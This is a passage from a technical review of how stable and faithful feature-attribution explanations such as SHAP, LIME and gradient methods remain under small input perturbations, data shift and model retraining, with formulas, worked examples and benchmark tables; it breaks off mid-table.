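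The choice of R affects the score even when every explanation is exactly right. Suppose a linear model contains the term 2x₁, and x₁ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. An evaluator removes x₁ by setting it to its training mean and records the absolute change in output, which averages 1.60 if x₁ is normally distributed. If the mean of x₁ then rises to 1 and the evaluator keeps the old replacement value, the average change becomes 2.33. The score rises by 46% although the model uses x₁ exactly as before. Ozechi's fraud study has a similar set-up, replacing the top five features with their medians from the training period. Updating the replacement values would avoid this effect, but the scores before and after the shift would measure different things.

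The perturbations used to build an explanation can be unrealistic even without any shift between P and Q. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) tests for this by measuring the divergence between the inputs that LIME samples and the real data. Burger checked artificial census records made by adding normally distributed noise to real ones, and found impossible values, such as negative capital gains, in 73% of them. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. Most people have zero capital gains and zero capital losses, so noise makes each value negative about half the time, and at least one of them negative about three-quarters of the time. A surrogate fitted to such records learns the black box's behaviour largely from impossible inputs.

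Finally, removing features from an input that is already unusual makes it even more unusual. ROAR and F-Fidelity can't easily solve this problem, because both need labels, which new data often lack. Chrysostomou and Aletras left out remove-and-retrain tests because they wanted to study models that had never trained on the new domain.

A random baseline addresses several of these problems because random attributions go through the same model, inputs, replacement values and removal procedure as the real ones. It doesn't address all of them, and on images the random masks still need to have the same shape as the attribution's masks.

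Another option is to find the best and worst scores any ranking of the features could achieve and place the attribution's score between them. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) does this for a metric based on the average drop in output as features are removed. It uses toy models to show that these limits depend on a model's inner workings, which can make comparisons between models misleading. A shift in the inputs can also change the limits, even for a fixed model. The drawback is that finding the limits takes a lot of computation.

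### A bound for explanations of hidden activations

Sparse autoencoders and similar tools explain a language model's hidden activations rather than its inputs, by writing each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a learned dictionary. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithfulness gap, Δ, which measures how far the dictionary's main directions are from those the model uses on new data. The paper proves that the avoidable error from projecting the new activations onto the dictionary's directions lies between two multiples of Δ², and that the gap can be larger when the activations shift more. Its correction rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it, using about 2,000 unlabelled activation vectors. On prompts designed to provoke false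 statements, this raised normalised comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, from 0.74 to 0.96 for GPT-2 Small, but only from 0.789 to 0.794 for the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The bound applies to how well the dictionary can reconstruct activations, which is not the same as faithfulness. Rotating GPT-2's dictionary without refitting it closed the gap completely, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44.

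## Stability under small changes to the input

A test of input stability changes the input slightly while keeping the model and the reference distribution R fixed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. An image classifier labelled both versions a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the gradient attributions for the two looked very different.

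### Measuring the change in an attribution

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure the largest change in the attribution per unit of change in the input, among all inputs x′ within a distance ε of x:

L̂(x) = max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂

L̂(x), the local Lipschitz estimate, approximates the attribution's Lipschitz constant near x. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Finding the maximum requires a search, and a short search can miss it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Fewer evaluations tend to make a method look more stable, but LIME still appeared especially unstable on handwritten digits.

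Categorical data such as criminal records can't be changed by tiny amounts, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead take the maximum over real test inputs within ε of x. But an unusual person may have no neighbours that close, and then there is nothing to compare.

Yeh and colleagues leave out the division and call the result max-sensitivity:

SENS_MAX(x) = max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r} ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

Max-sensitivity cannot exceed r times the largest Lipschitz ratio within the same radius, but it can be finite when that ratio is unbounded. For example, the function max(0, x), a standard building block of neural networks, has a gradient of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Between −0.001 and 0.001, the gradient changes by 1 over a distance of 0.002, which gives a ratio of 500. As the two inputs move closer to zero, the ratio grows without limit, while max-sensitivity stays at 1.

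Bhatt and colleagues compare x only with a neighbourhood N_r of points from the dataset that lie within r of x and get the same prediction. They define both a maximum and an average:

μ_M(x) = max_{z∈N_r} D(φ(x), φ(z))

μ_A(x) = Σ_{z∈N_r} p_x(z) D(φ(x), φ(z))

Here D is any distance between attributions, and p_x weights each neighbour. The maximum detects a rare jump that the average could hide.

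A model can also reach the same class in a different way after a small change to the input, in which case a good attribution ought to change too. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore compare the change in the attribution with the change inside the model. They start with relative input stability, in which the inner divisions are feature by feature:

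RIS(x) = max_{x′} ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′))/φ(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′)/x‖, ε_min)

The small constant ε_min prevents division by zero. Relative representation stability replaces the input change in the denominator with the proportional change in a hidden layer's activations. Relative output stability uses ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ instead, where h gives the model's raw class scores. All three measures apply only when the model predicts the same class for x and x′. Despite their names, a higher value means a less stable attribution.

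Other researchers compare only the order of the features. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that x and x′ have in common. Spearman's correlation compares the features' positions in the two rankings, and Kendall's is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. If the scores change from (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) to (0.39, 0.40, 0.21), the distance between them is only 0.014, but top-1 overlap falls from 1 to 0, Spearman's correlation to 0.5 and Kendall's to 0.33. A change from (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) to (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) is a much larger distance, 0.61, but doesn't alter the ranking.

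All these measures keep the model fixed. They differ in the following ways:

| Measure | Inputs compared with x | Same predicted class required? | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Any within ε, or test inputs within ε | No | Largest change per unit of input change |
| Max-sensitivity (Yeh) | Any within r | No | Largest change |
| Maximum and average sensitivity (Bhatt) | Dataset points within r | Yes | Largest or average change |
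| Relative stability | Copies with small added noise | Yes | Largest proportional change, relative to the input, hidden layer or output |
| Top-k overlap, rank correlation | Chosen by the evaluator | Chosen by the evaluator | Agreement in ranking |

### How distance and radius change the verdict

The gradient of max(0, x) at x = 0.05 is perfectly stable within a radius of 0.01, but within a radius of 0.1 its max-sensitivity is 1, the highest value possible for this function. A stability score is therefore hard to interpret unless the radius is stated.

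The meaning of a radius also depends on how distance is measured. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value may change by up to 0.1, the image can move a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. This is about 55 times as far as a Euclidean radius of 0.1 allows. With that smaller limit, each value can change by only about 0.002 if all of them change equally.

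Noise that looks harmless can also change the prediction. In *Rethinking Robustness*, adding random noise of up to 0.05 per value to one image made the model misclassify about half of the noisy copies. Noise of up to 0.06 raised that to 85%. At the higher noise level, an evaluator who keeps all the copies is mostly comparing explanations of different predictions, but keeping only the correctly classified copies discards most of the sample.

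The paper instead counts two inputs as similar only if the model's raw scores for the predicted class are also close. It trains a separate image generator for every input to produce such neighbours, then measures the average distance between the attributions. Ordinary sensitivity ranked Integrated Gradients last for stability on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 83.9% accuracy, but fourth on a barely trained one with 56.9% accuracy. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both models.

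*Rethinking Robustness* treats a consistent ranking of attribution methods across models as a strength, but the ranking should change for some models. The plain gradient is perfectly stable on any linear model but can change abruptly between nearby inputs on a network with kinks, so a measure that always ranked the methods the same way would miss this difference.

### Scale, constant attributions and sampling noise

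The linear model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ shows why comparing methods by raw distance is unfair. Its gradient is (2, 1, 0) everywhere, so the gradient's Lipschitz estimate is 0. SHAP scores with reference means of zero change from (2, 1, 0) to (2.2, 1, 0) when x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, which gives an estimate of 2. Both methods describe the model exactly. The SHAP scores must change to satisfy efficiency, because the output has risen by 0.2.

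Multiplying the scores by a constant has a similar effect. Dividing an attribution by 100 also divides its max-sensitivity by 100, though every ranking stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues use proportional changes for this reason, but changes in very small scores can then dominate the result. A rise from 0.001 to 0.011, for example, counts as a change of 1,000%. For a feature with a score of exactly 0, such as x₃ in the linear model, the proportional change is undefined unless the software adds a rule for this case.

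An attribution that gives every input the same scores is perfectly stable by any of the distance-based measures, as Yeh and colleagues point out for their own metric. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) tested such a constant attribution. Its scores did not change when they added noise to the input, while those from the gradient multiplied by the input changed by 0.136 on average. When they used the top-ranked features to predict the outcome, the features from the gradient method explained 87% of the variance and those from the constant attribution explained none.

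A random baseline is of little help in judging stability. If the evaluator draws new random scores for every input, the baseline is so unstable that almost any method beats it, whereas reusing a single draw makes it perfectly stable.

LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling-based version of SHAP, can also give different scores in two runs on the same input. Suppose each of ten scores has independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The scores from two runs then typically differ by a Euclidean distance of about √20 × 0.01 ≈ 0.045. If the second run is on an input 0.001 away, the Lipschitz ratio is about 45, even if the true attribution has not changed. Taking the maximum over many neighbours raises the ratio further because it selects the runs whose random errors differ most. Using the same random samples for both inputs, or averaging many runs, reduces the error.

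Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measured this noise separately by leaving the input unchanged and running each method 50 times. For each pair of features they calculate how far the two distributions of scores overlap:

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫min(p, q) / ∫max(p, q)

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For two normal distributions with equal spread, it is 0.55 if their means are one standard deviation apart and 0.98 if they are four apart. Conti and colleagues then find the largest k for which every feature in the top k is separated from the next one by at least a chosen threshold, so a user can trust the order of the top k features.

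A comparison of LIME and SHAP on random forests used the same number of samples and the same reference data for each method. SHAP's reliable ranking was at least as long as LIME's for all 50 test cases on two datasets, 96% on a third and 74% on a fourth. On the first two, SHAP gave almost identical scores in every run. A method with no random step, such as the plain gradient, would do perfectly in this test, however much its scores changed when the input changed.

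### Benchmark results

Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, compared attribution methods on about 50 tabular datasets. For one dataset, on diamond prices, they explained a neural network's predictions for 1,000 inputs and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table shows sensitivity multiplied by 100, and lower values mean more stable explanations.

| Method | Sensitivity × 100 |
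|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.033 |
| SHAP (sampled Shapley values) | 0.068 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.069 |
| DeepLift | 0.073 |
| LIME | 0.076 |

Plain-gradient explanations changed about half as much as those from the other methods. Across all the datasets, the gradient was the most stable method for neural networks in 52% of cases, compared with 38% for SHAP. However, part of that gap arises because gradients and total contributions have different units. The gradient was also by far the least faithful method on the diamond data, with a faithfulness correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.88 for SHAP. The remaining five methods were similarly stable. When Sithakoul and colleagues replaced the network with boosted decision trees, LIME, SHAP and KernelSHAP had stability scores between 0.067 and 0.068.

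SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients, which can make the gradient more stable. It was the most stable of the methods that Agarwal and colleagues compared on three tabular datasets. Yeh and colleagues found in 2019 that it lowered the gradient's max-sensitivity on handwritten digits from 0.86 to 0.23. When they multiplied the gradients by the input, smoothing halved max-sensitivity on handwritten digits and ImageNet but left it at 1.15 on CIFAR-10.

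*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that samples continuous inputs both have a Lipschitz constant proportional to the model's largest gradient divided by σ, the standard deviation of the noise. For max(0, x), the gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, and SmoothGrad turns this jump into a gradual rise with a slope of at most 0.4/σ. Adding more noise makes the attribution more stable, but the attribution then describes a wider region around the input. At x = −0.05, for example, the true gradient is 0, but SmoothGrad with σ = 1 gives 0.48.

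Stability and faithfulness scores can also diverge in newer methods. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) found that Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, could be highly sensitive despite reasonable comprehensiveness or sufficiency. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a new weighting to Integrated Gradients. On eleven image classifiers, the resulting method was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method, with comparable faithfulness. The paper divides the change in an attribution into one part due to the weights and another due to the model's response to the new input. Stronger regularization lowers the upper limit on only the first part.

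### Bounds for methods that remove features

Some limits on instability follow from the model itself. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, assume that the model's output is Lipschitz with constant L and never exceeds B in absolute value. For methods that score features by removing them, they prove that

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f, x′)‖₂ ≤ g · h · ‖x − x′‖₂

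where g depends on how the method fills in removed features and h on how it combines the results. For Shapley values h is 2√d, and the proof is short if the method uses a baseline or independent removal:

1. Moving the input from x to x′ changes the model's output by at most L‖x − x′‖, whichever features the method has replaced.
2. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most 2L‖x − x′‖.
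3. There are d scores, so the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most √d times as large.

The factor is also 2√d for methods that remove one feature at a time, but it is √d for RISE, which averages outputs instead of differences.

With conditional removal, changing a known feature also changes the values the method fills in for the others. Lin and colleagues therefore add a constant M, which bounds how fast the distribution of the missing features can change with the known ones. The factor g becomes L + 2BM. M is zero if the features are independent and grows with correlation. For two normally distributed features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their formula gives M = 1.54. If L and B are both 1, g is then 4.1, compared with 1 for independent features.

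These are worst-case limits, and the actual change can be much smaller. The linear model 2x₁ + x₂ has L = √5, so the bound for its three SHAP scores is 2√3 × √5, or about 7.7, per unit of input change, while the true maximum is 2. The extra instability from conditional removal can also be much smaller than 2BM. For a model that outputs x₁, with the same correlation of 0.9, the largest rate of change in the Shapley values is 1.11 with conditional removal and 1 with independent removal.

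Lin and colleagues prove a similar bound for a change in the model, from f to f′, with the input fixed:

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖₂ ≤ h · ‖f − f′‖

The term ‖f − f′‖ is the largest gap between the two models' outputs, and here conditional removal has the advantage.

| Removal | Factor g for a change in the input | Inputs that count towards the gap between models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | L | All possible inputs |
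| Independent (marginal) | L | All possible inputs |
| Conditional | L + 2BM | Realistic inputs only |

Suppose two features always have the same value, and one model outputs x₁ while another outputs x₂. The models agree on all realistic inputs. At x = (1, 1), with reference means of zero, independent removal gives attributions of (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second, while conditional removal gives (½, ½) for both. Retraining can easily replace one such model with the other, which changes the attributions under independent removal. A developer can also alter a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME or SHAP.

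The bounds assume that the method calculates conditional expectations exactly, but in practice it has to estimate them. They also suggest that training a smoother model makes attributions more stable. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had more stable Shapley values. With a fixed reference, efficiency requires the scores to change by a distance of at least |f(x) − f(x′)|/√d, so only a constant model could have constant attributions.

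### When adding features leaves the prediction unchanged

The other kind of "stability" is whether the prediction stays the same when an evaluator restores features that an explanation left out. It is unrelated to the Lipschitz estimate of an attribution.

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, use a photograph of a goldfish as an example. SHAP selected a quarter of the image, and from that quarter alone the classifier predicted "goldfish" with a probability of 95.9%. With one more patch restored, the classifier predicted "axolotl" with a probability of 55.1%.

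A selected set is hard stable with radius r if restoring any r or fewer features leaves the prediction unchanged. (Xue and colleagues call this incremental stability.) Checking every combination is usually impossible, so they change the classifier to make a proof possible. Their multiplicative smoothing runs the original classifier h on many randomly masked copies of the input and averages the results:

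g(x, α) = E_s[h(x ⊙ α ⊙ s)]

The vector α marks the selected features with 1 and the others with 0. The random mask s keeps each feature with probability λ. Restoring one feature affects only the copies in which s keeps it, so it changes each class probability by at most λ. The gap between the top class, with probability g_A, and the runner-up, with g_B, then shrinks by at most 2λ per feature, which gives a guaranteed radius of

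r = (g_A − g_B)/(2λ)

With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 and λ = 1/8, r is 3.4, so restoring up to three features cannot change the prediction. The gap between the two probabilities can't exceed 1, so λ must be at most ½ to guarantee even one feature. A small λ gives a larger radius but leaves the classifier very little of the image, which lowers its accuracy. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original.

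Jin and colleagues avoid both problems by asking how often the prediction survives. Their soft stability is measured by the stability rate τ_r, the probability that the prediction stays the same after someone restores a random set of up to r features. It can be estimated by sampling N such sets, and the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

738 samples are enough to estimate the stability rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the model or the number of features. In one example, a LIME explanation of a vision transformer's prediction was hard stable only up to a radius of 2, because restoring three particular features changed the prediction from "loggerhead sea turtle" to "coral reef". The stability rate shows whether such a failure is typical or rare.

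If 59 sampled sets all preserve the prediction, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of sets would change it. Jin and colleagues present this as a certificate of hard stability, but it does not prove that no set would change the prediction. With 150 masked features and r = 3, there are 562,626 possible sets, so if only one of them changed the prediction, a sample of 59 would almost certainly miss it.

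A set that includes every feature is perfectly stable, much as an attribution that is the same for every input is perfectly stable under input changes. The guarantees are therefore useful only for small sets. They also depend on the model's predictions for heavily masked inputs, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

### From small perturbations to natural shifts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola chose a local measure because they saw no reason to expect similar explanations for very distant inputs. A natural shift can move inputs much further than ε, and it often changes many features together in ways that random noise rarely does.

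A mathematical link exists, but it needs a strong assumption. Sengupta and colleagues show that if an attribution is Lipschitz with constant L_φ over the whole input space, then

‖E_{x∼Q}[φ(x)] − E_{x∼P}[φ(x)]‖ ≤ L_φ · W₁(P, Q)

The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn P into Q. In the linear model 2x₁ + x₂, suppose the mean of x₁ rises from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes. W₁ is then 1, and the SHAP scores have Lipschitz constant L_φ = 2, so the average attribution can change by at most 2. With the training data as the reference R, it changes by exactly 2. If the analyst updates R to match Q, the average stays the same, but the scores change even for an individual whose data did not. Input stability does not measure this change in individual scores because it holds R fixed.

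The bound also concerns only averages, and a local test doesn't supply the constant the bound needs. Suppose a model outputs max(0, x − 2) and all the training inputs lie between −1 and 1. The gradient is zero there, so every small-perturbation test on the training distribution P gives a perfect score. If the inputs later shift to between 1 and 3, their range includes x = 2, where the gradient jumps from 0 to 1. An evaluator could find that jump without labels by repeating the test on inputs from the test distribution Q.

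## Stability when the data shift or the model is retrained

An attribution that barely changes under small perturbations can still change substantially after deployment, either because the input data shift or because developers retrain the model on newer data. If only the inputs shift, the new scores can still be correct, and analysts can use the change in scores to detect the shift. Retraining changes the function that the scores describe, so the same person with the same data may get a different explanation.

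### A fixed model on shifted inputs

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the model f(x) = x₁ + x₂. In the training data, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1 and x₂ is uniform between 1 and 2, independently of x₁. In the new data, the two ranges swap. The outputs keep the same distribution, which runs from 1 to 3 with a peak at 2, so an engineer who monitors only the predictions will not notice the shift.

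The SHAP scores do change. With the training data as the reference R, they are x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 1.5. On the training data, both scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and average zero. On the new data, the first averages 1 and the second averages −1. These scores are correct because, compared with a typical training example, x₁ now raises the output by one unit and x₂ lowers it by one.

The change disappears if the analyst updates R to match the new data. The scores are then x₁ − 1.5 and x₂ − 0.5, and both lie between −0.5 and 0.5 again. Detecting a shift by comparing attributions over time therefore requires keeping R fixed.

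In this example, the Wasserstein bound from Sengupta and colleagues equals the actual change in the average attribution. Turning P into Q means moving every input by 1 in one coordinate and −1 in the other, a distance of √2. The scores change exactly as fast as the inputs, so their Lipschitz constant is 1 and the bound is √2. The average attribution moves from (0, 0) to (1, −1), also a distance of √2. The bound doesn't help with tree ensembles because their outputs jump at every split, so their SHAP scores generally have no finite Lipschitz constant.

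### What an average hides

The average attribution can also stay the same while individual attributions change a lot. Suppose the model outputs x₁, the reference mean is zero, and the standard deviation of x₁ rises from 1 to 2. The SHAP score equals x₁, so its average remains zero, but its typical magnitude doubles.

Averaging absolute scores would reveal that change but can miss a change in a small group. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, trained a model on the first three months of a synthetic set of card transactions, about 0.5% of them fraudulent, and explained its outputs in each later month. Wu built a profile for each month by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP scores and rescaling the averages to sum to one. The Jensen–Shannon distance between consecutive months' profiles, which is zero when they are identical, averaged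 0.012 for all transactions and 0.057 for fraudulent ones. Fraud is so rare that its explanations hardly affect the overall profile.

Part of this gap may be sampling noise. Wu used up to 2,000 transactions per month for the overall figure, but each month had only 258 to 592 frauds. Cutting the overall sample from 2,000 to 1,000 raised the overall distance from 0.012 to 0.017. If that trend continued down to 400 transactions, the distance would be about 0.027, still less than half the figure for fraud.

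### Using attributions to detect a shift

Mougan and colleagues turn the comparison into a test that needs no labels:

1. Compute attributions for held-out data from the training distribution and for the new data, with the same model.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart.
3. Measure its area under the curve (AUC) on attributions it has not seen. A value near 0.5 means that it cannot distinguish them, and a higher value indicates a shift.

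Attributions contain at least as much information about a shift as predictions do. This follows from efficiency, which means that each prediction equals a reference value plus the sum of its attributions. If the reference is fixed and the attributions have the same distribution on both datasets, the predictions do too. The swapped ranges show that predictions can have the same distribution on both datasets even when the attributions do not.

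The test also does not respond to changes that do not matter to the model. When Mougan and colleagues moved an irrelevant third feature by one unit, a statistical test detected a shift in the inputs but not in the SHAP scores. In another experiment, they raised the correlation between two normally distributed features from 0 to 0.2 and explained a model trained to predict their product. Tests on each feature separately detected no shift, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, because neither feature's own distribution had changed. For the SHAP scores, the p-values were below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The scores shifted because, with an uncorrelated reference and independent removal, each feature's score is x₁x₂/2, and its average rises from 0 to 0.1. A test on both inputs jointly would also have detected the shift, but it could not show whether the model was affected.

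For their test on real data, they trained a model on 2014 US census data from California to predict who commutes for more than 20 minutes, then compared its attributions on that data with its attributions on 2018 data from each state and Puerto Rico. The attributions differed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) applies the same kind of classifier to two social groups instead of two periods, to check whether a model treats them alike.

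Mougan and colleagues used a linear classifier because its coefficients identify the features behind a shift, but such a classifier can miss some shifts. In the example where the spread of x₁ doubles, its AUC is exactly 0.5, because an attribution from the new data is as likely to be above one from the old data as below it. A more flexible classifier could tell new attributions from old ones by their magnitude.

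*FMMO* (2026) rules out LIME for monitoring because its random sampling makes real changes hard to distinguish from noise. This noise is a serious problem when comparing two explanations of one input, but it matters less when comparing two large sets of explanations, because it affects both sets in much the same way and mainly makes small shifts harder to detect.

Tests of this kind cannot detect a pure concept shift, and an alarm does not mean that accuracy has fallen. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) notes that earlier work on such alarms had not examined whether they go off before a model fails.

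Accuracy can also fall with little visible change in the explanations. Ozechi applied a fixed anomaly detector to four successive periods of card transactions. Its F1 score dropped from 0.27 to 0.20, while the share of importance held by the top five features went only from 0.18 to 0.17. That share is a coarse measure, though, because it doesn't show whether the top five are still the same features.

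### What retraining adds

Wu repeated the fraud audit with a model retrained every month on all the data so far. The table shows the average distance between consecutive months and the lowest Kendall correlation between any month's feature ranking and the first month's.

| Transactions | Distance, fixed model | Distance, monthly retraining | Lowest correlation, fixed model | Lowest correlation, monthly retraining |
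|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.012 | 0.037 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Fraudulent | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Top 1% by fraud score | 0.043 | 0.061 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Retraining tripled the month-to-month change for all transactions. Some of the increase may reflect real learning, because each model had more data than the one before. Wu notes that retraining also changes which transactions are in the top 1%, the group that fraud analysts would review.

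Changes like these matter to people who act on an explanation. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) describes a loan applicant who learns that a low salary was the main reason for a rejection and sets out to earn more. If the lender then updates the model and credit score becomes the main factor, the higher salary may not help.

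### From a shift in the data to a shift in the gradients

To work out how much an explanation can change, Meyer and colleagues consider a model with parameters θ₁, trained on a dataset D₁. Developers fine-tune it on a shifted dataset D₂ of the same size, which gives parameters θ₂. The distance between the datasets comes from pairing each row of one with a row of the other so that the total distance between paired inputs is as small as possible:

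d(D₁, D₂) = min_π Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x′_π(i)‖₂

Here π ranges over all possible pairings. Their first theorem bounds the change in the parameters:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖₂ ≤ √(L_x d(D₁, D₂)/γ) + C

L_x is the Lipschitz constant of the original model. The weight decay γ sets the strength of a penalty, γ‖θ‖², that training adds to the loss, and C is a constant that depends on the problem. The argument runs as follows:

1. The inputs have moved by a total of d, so the original model's loss on the new data is higher than before by at most about L_x d.
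2. Fine-tuning can remove roughly that much loss. The constant C allows for the fact that the best achievable loss is not zero.
3. Weight decay makes the loss curve upwards around its minimum, so parameters at a distance r from the minimum have an excess loss of at least γr².
4. Therefore γ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² is at most about L_x d, and taking the square root gives the bound.

Because of the square root, quadrupling the weight decay halves the first term. The proof assumes that the loss is locally quadratic and that training always finds a unique minimum. Neural networks usually have many minima, so a network retrained from scratch can end up much further from the original than the bound suggests.

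The next step goes from parameters to explanations, which here are plain gradients:

E_x‖∇ₓf(x; θ₂) − ∇ₓf(x; θ₁)‖₂ ≤ K ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖₂

K is the average rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in a straight line from θ₁ to θ₂. For a linear model without an intercept, the gradient is the parameter vector, so K is 1. For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, Meyer and colleagues bound K by the average size of the weights plus a term proportional to β, the maximum curvature of the activation function. This bound does not cover the standard ReLU activation, max(0, x), because its curvature is unlimited at the kink. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, has a parameter that controls its curvature.

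The theory therefore predicts that stronger weight decay and smoother activations make gradients more stable. Meyer and colleagues intend it to guide these choices and do not expect the bounds to be numerically tight.

The bound is of little use under concept shift, because its distance between datasets ignores the labels. Suppose the inputs stay the same but their relation to the outcome changes from 2x₁ + x₂ to x₁ + 2x₂. The distance d is zero, yet a well-trained linear model's gradient moves from (2, 1) to (1, 2), a distance of 1.41. The constant C would have to account for the entire change.

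### Measuring stability after retraining

Meyer and colleagues used networks with five layers of 50 units to test these predictions on three datasets. The WHO data concern whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median, HELOC concerns loan decisions, and Adult concerns whether a person earns more than $50,000. For HELOC and Adult, they created shifts by adding normally distributed noise to the training inputs. For WHO, they trained one model on data from before 2012 and another on the full dataset.

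Retraining from scratch on the WHO data changed the gradients by 0.295 on average without weight decay, by 0.150 with weight decay of γ = 0.001, and by 0.003 with γ = 0.01. At γ = 0.001, replacing ReLU with a smooth softplus lowered the change from 0.150 to 0.076. Fine-tuning the old model instead of retraining from scratch reduced the change in parameters from 3.50 to 1.53, but reduced the change in gradients only from 0.150 to 0.122.

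The fifty-fold drop in gradient distance from γ = 0.001 to γ = 0.01 probably overstates the gain in stability. Strong weight decay shrinks the weights and therefore the gradients, so the distance between two gradients falls even if their feature rankings differ as much as before. Scale does not affect top-k overlap, which also improved with weight decay on HELOC.

The table shows the average share of the top five features that two models had in common for the same input. A feature counted as shared only if its score had the same sign in both models. All networks used ReLU and γ = 0.001, and the artificial noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The last column gives the expected overlap of two random sets of five features, ignoring signs.

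| Data (number of features) | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO (18) | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| HELOC (23) | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Adult (6) | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The high values for Adult mean little, because any two sets of five features chosen from six share at least four. On HELOC, the two models' explanations matched on all five features and their signs for 1% of inputs with the plain gradient, 9% with KernelSHAP and 90% with SmoothGrad.

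SmoothGrad was by far the most stable method on WHO and HELOC, perhaps because its averaging dampens local changes in the model. The experiment did not measure whether SmoothGrad's scores were faithful to each new model. Some of the disagreement for LIME and KernelSHAP may be sampling noise.

On HELOC, gradients also stayed closer to the originals with lower learning rates, larger batches and fewer passes through the data, although the theory does not cover these settings. Meyer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning where possible, with a low-curvature softplus and as much weight decay as accuracy allows.

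These findings depend on the attribution method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three chest X-ray classifiers before and after fine-tuning. They kept only images that all three classified correctly at both stages, and measured the intersection over union of the areas highlighted before and after fine-tuning.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
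|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3's explanations were the most stable under one method, and DenseNet201's were the most stable under the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that any claim that a model's explanations are stable must name the method. The overlap measure adds some uncertainty because it gives broad maps higher scores. Two random areas that each cover 80% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.67, compared with 0.33 if each covers half.

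### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta and colleagues combine several kinds of stability in their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI). It rests on four axioms:

1. A small perturbation of the input should change the explanation only slightly.
2. If one feature becomes a copy of another, merging the two before or after computing the explanation should give the same result.
3. As changes to the model become smaller, the explanation should change less and less, and its reliability score should approach 1.
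4. A small shift in the input distribution should move the average explanation only slightly, as in the Wasserstein bound.

For each kind of change, the analyst measures the drift Δ, which is the expected distance between the explanations before and after, and computes

ERI = 1/(1 + Δ)

A score of 1 means no change, and a drift of 1 gives a score of 0.5. Another version compares explanations at consecutive steps of a time series.

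The benchmark covers images, brain recordings (EEG), movement data from wearable sensors and Norwegian electricity demand. The table shows the drift between successive versions of a model during training. Lower drift should mean more reliable explanations.

| Method | EEG | Movement | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
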